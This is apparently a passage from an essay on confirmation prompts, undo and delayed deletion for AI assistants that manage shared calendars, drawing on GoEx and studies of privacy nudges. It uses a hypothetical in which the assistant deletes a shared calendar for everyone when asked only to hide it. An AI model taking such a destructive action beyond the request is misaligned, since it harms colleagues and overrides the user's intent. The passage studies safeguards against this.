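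A broader review, *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, pooled the results of 54 papers and found that nudges can influence what people disclose, but could not establish which kinds work best. This is some reason to think that a prompt's wording and layout matter, but it doesn't help a designer choose between a list of names and a total.

The Facebook results carry over to removals in one important respect. In both cases, a person is about to affect others whom the screen doesn't normally show, and may have forgotten who those others are. Priya could be as surprised to see a client's name on the list for Launch as the participant was to see a stranger's face.

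The two cases also differ. A Facebook user wrote the post and already knew what it was, whereas Priya has to check both who is affected and whether her assistant has chosen the right operation. The pictures appeared beside the text box and didn't interrupt anyone, while a confirmation prompt stops the task, so it is harder to miss but more irritating. Participants in the pilot posted about twice a day, but Priya might delete a shared calendar once a year, so she would have less chance to get used to that prompt unless it looks like the ones she sees all day.

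Five random pictures would also be a poor choice for a removal. Suppose a calendar has 400 subscribers, of whom 10 are clients. The chance that five random names include at least one client is

1 − (390/400)(389/399)(388/398)(387/397)(386/396) ≈ 12%

A random sample gives an impression of the audience, which may be enough to make someone reconsider a joke. Before a deletion, listing the clients first makes more sense.

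A proper test with removals would need more people and random assignment. *Behavioral contagion on social media* describes an experiment that could serve as a rough model. After clicking "submit" on a photo, some participants saw an extra window that reminded them of the potential audience and let them reverse their decision. Each of the four groups had between 123 and 145 people. A test with removals could show different groups an identifier, a total, or the names of the people affected, and record how many participants stopped a deletion they had never asked for.

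### The case for undo

Instead of asking the user beforehand, a tool can let the agent act and make its actions easy to reverse. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposed action. Their software, GoEx, runs actions that a language model has chosen and tries to let the user undo them.

GoEx undoes actions by one of two methods. With *reversal*, the software pairs each action with another that undoes it. A developer can supply these pairs, or the model can propose them. GoEx can test a proposed pair before relying on it. For files, it runs both actions on a copy of the folder and compares the result with the original. Copying a whole database would take too many resources, so the model generates a minimal version of it for the test. With *versioning*, the software keeps the earlier state or leaves a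 database change uncommitted until the user accepts it. Versioning gives a stronger guarantee but takes more storage or time.

For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEx falls back on *damage confinement*, which limits what the agent can do. A user might let an agent read email but not send it. The equivalent for Priya would be a credential that lets the agent hide calendars but not delete them. GoEx chooses credentials by checking whether the user's request mentions the service. That check would be too coarse here, because "remove the Launch calendar" mentions the calendar service whether Priya wants to hide the calendar or delete it.

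For online services, GoEx lets the model propose an undo and then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that this gives no guarantee, but reason that the model can be wrong at most once about each kind of action. One mistake would be enough to lose Launch, so a server that offers undo for shared objects should use only pairs of action and undo that its developer has tested.

When undo works, it can be better than a prompt. Let p be the chance that a call is mistaken, r the chance that a prompt makes the user catch the mistake, L the loss that remains after any undo, and c the cost of answering the prompt. Asking is worthwhile when

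p × r × L > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prompt takes Priya 5 seconds and that she catches half of all mistakes. If one in ten requests to hide a calendar is a mistake and each mistake takes 10 seconds to reverse, a prompt saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 seconds on average. That is less than the 5 seconds it takes, so the host shouldn't show one. Suppose also that each of a meeting's 40 guests loses two minutes when the assistant cancels the meeting and then restores it, or 4,800 seconds in total. Even if only one cancellation in 50 is a mistake, a prompt saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 4,800 = 48 seconds on average.

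If habituation reduces r from 0.5 to 0.05, the saving on the meeting falls to 4.8 seconds, and the prompt is no longer worth showing. One reason for the host to offer undo for hiding, then, is to keep Priya reading the prompt when she cancels a meeting.

### Where undo fails

Checking the result afterwards works poorly when the mistake is about who loses access. If Priya asked to hide the Launch calendar and her assistant deleted it for everyone, the calendar would disappear from her screen, as she expected. Her colleagues could notice the mistake, but they don't know what she asked for, so Tom may assume she meant to delete it. For Priya to catch the mistake, the assistant would have to report who lost access, and she would have to read that report as carefully as she would have read a prompt.

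Even if she notices quickly, an undo may not restore what other people lost.

| Mistaken action | What an undo can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding Launch | Priya's view of it | Nothing that matters |
| Leaving a calendar | Priya's access, if somebody shares it again | Meetings that she missed |
| Revoking Tom's access | His access, if the server saved his role | Anything he needed in the meantime |
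| Cancelling a meeting with 40 guests | The event, if it is still in the trash | The guests' replies, and perhaps the room |
| Transferring ownership of a calendar | Priya's ownership, if the new owner agrees to return it | The former arrangement, if the new owner refuses or has changed things |
| Deleting Launch for everyone | Nothing, because Google deletes calendars permanently | The calendar and its events |

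In most of these rows, the software can restore its own records but can't reverse what people did in response. Restoring a cancelled meeting after a guest has made other plans is an example of the phantom compensation that Trofimov and Novikov describe. GoEx's tests wouldn't detect this because they cover only the data.

A trash folder protects only the data, and only until the folder is emptied. In most designs, other people lose access to the object as soon as it goes into the trash, so a mistaken removal affects them until somebody restores it.

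Delayed deletion, with a week's notice to the other 11 people, protects them better because Launch keeps working for them in the meantime. If Priya only wanted to clear her screen, the deletion can be cancelled before it affects her colleagues. The notice also goes to the people most likely to recognise the mistake. They could become as used to notices as Priya is to prompts, so the server should send notices only for deletions that affect others.

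Google's deletion call takes effect immediately, so the calendar server would have to hold the pending deletion until the week is over, check that Priya still owns the calendar, and then make the call itself.

Some removals shouldn't wait. If Priya has shared a folder of salaries with the whole company, every hour of delay lets more people open it, and revoking access later won't erase what they've learned. Revoking access by mistake would do less harm, because she can restore it for anyone who needed it. The assistant should stop the sharing immediately and leave the folder unchanged.
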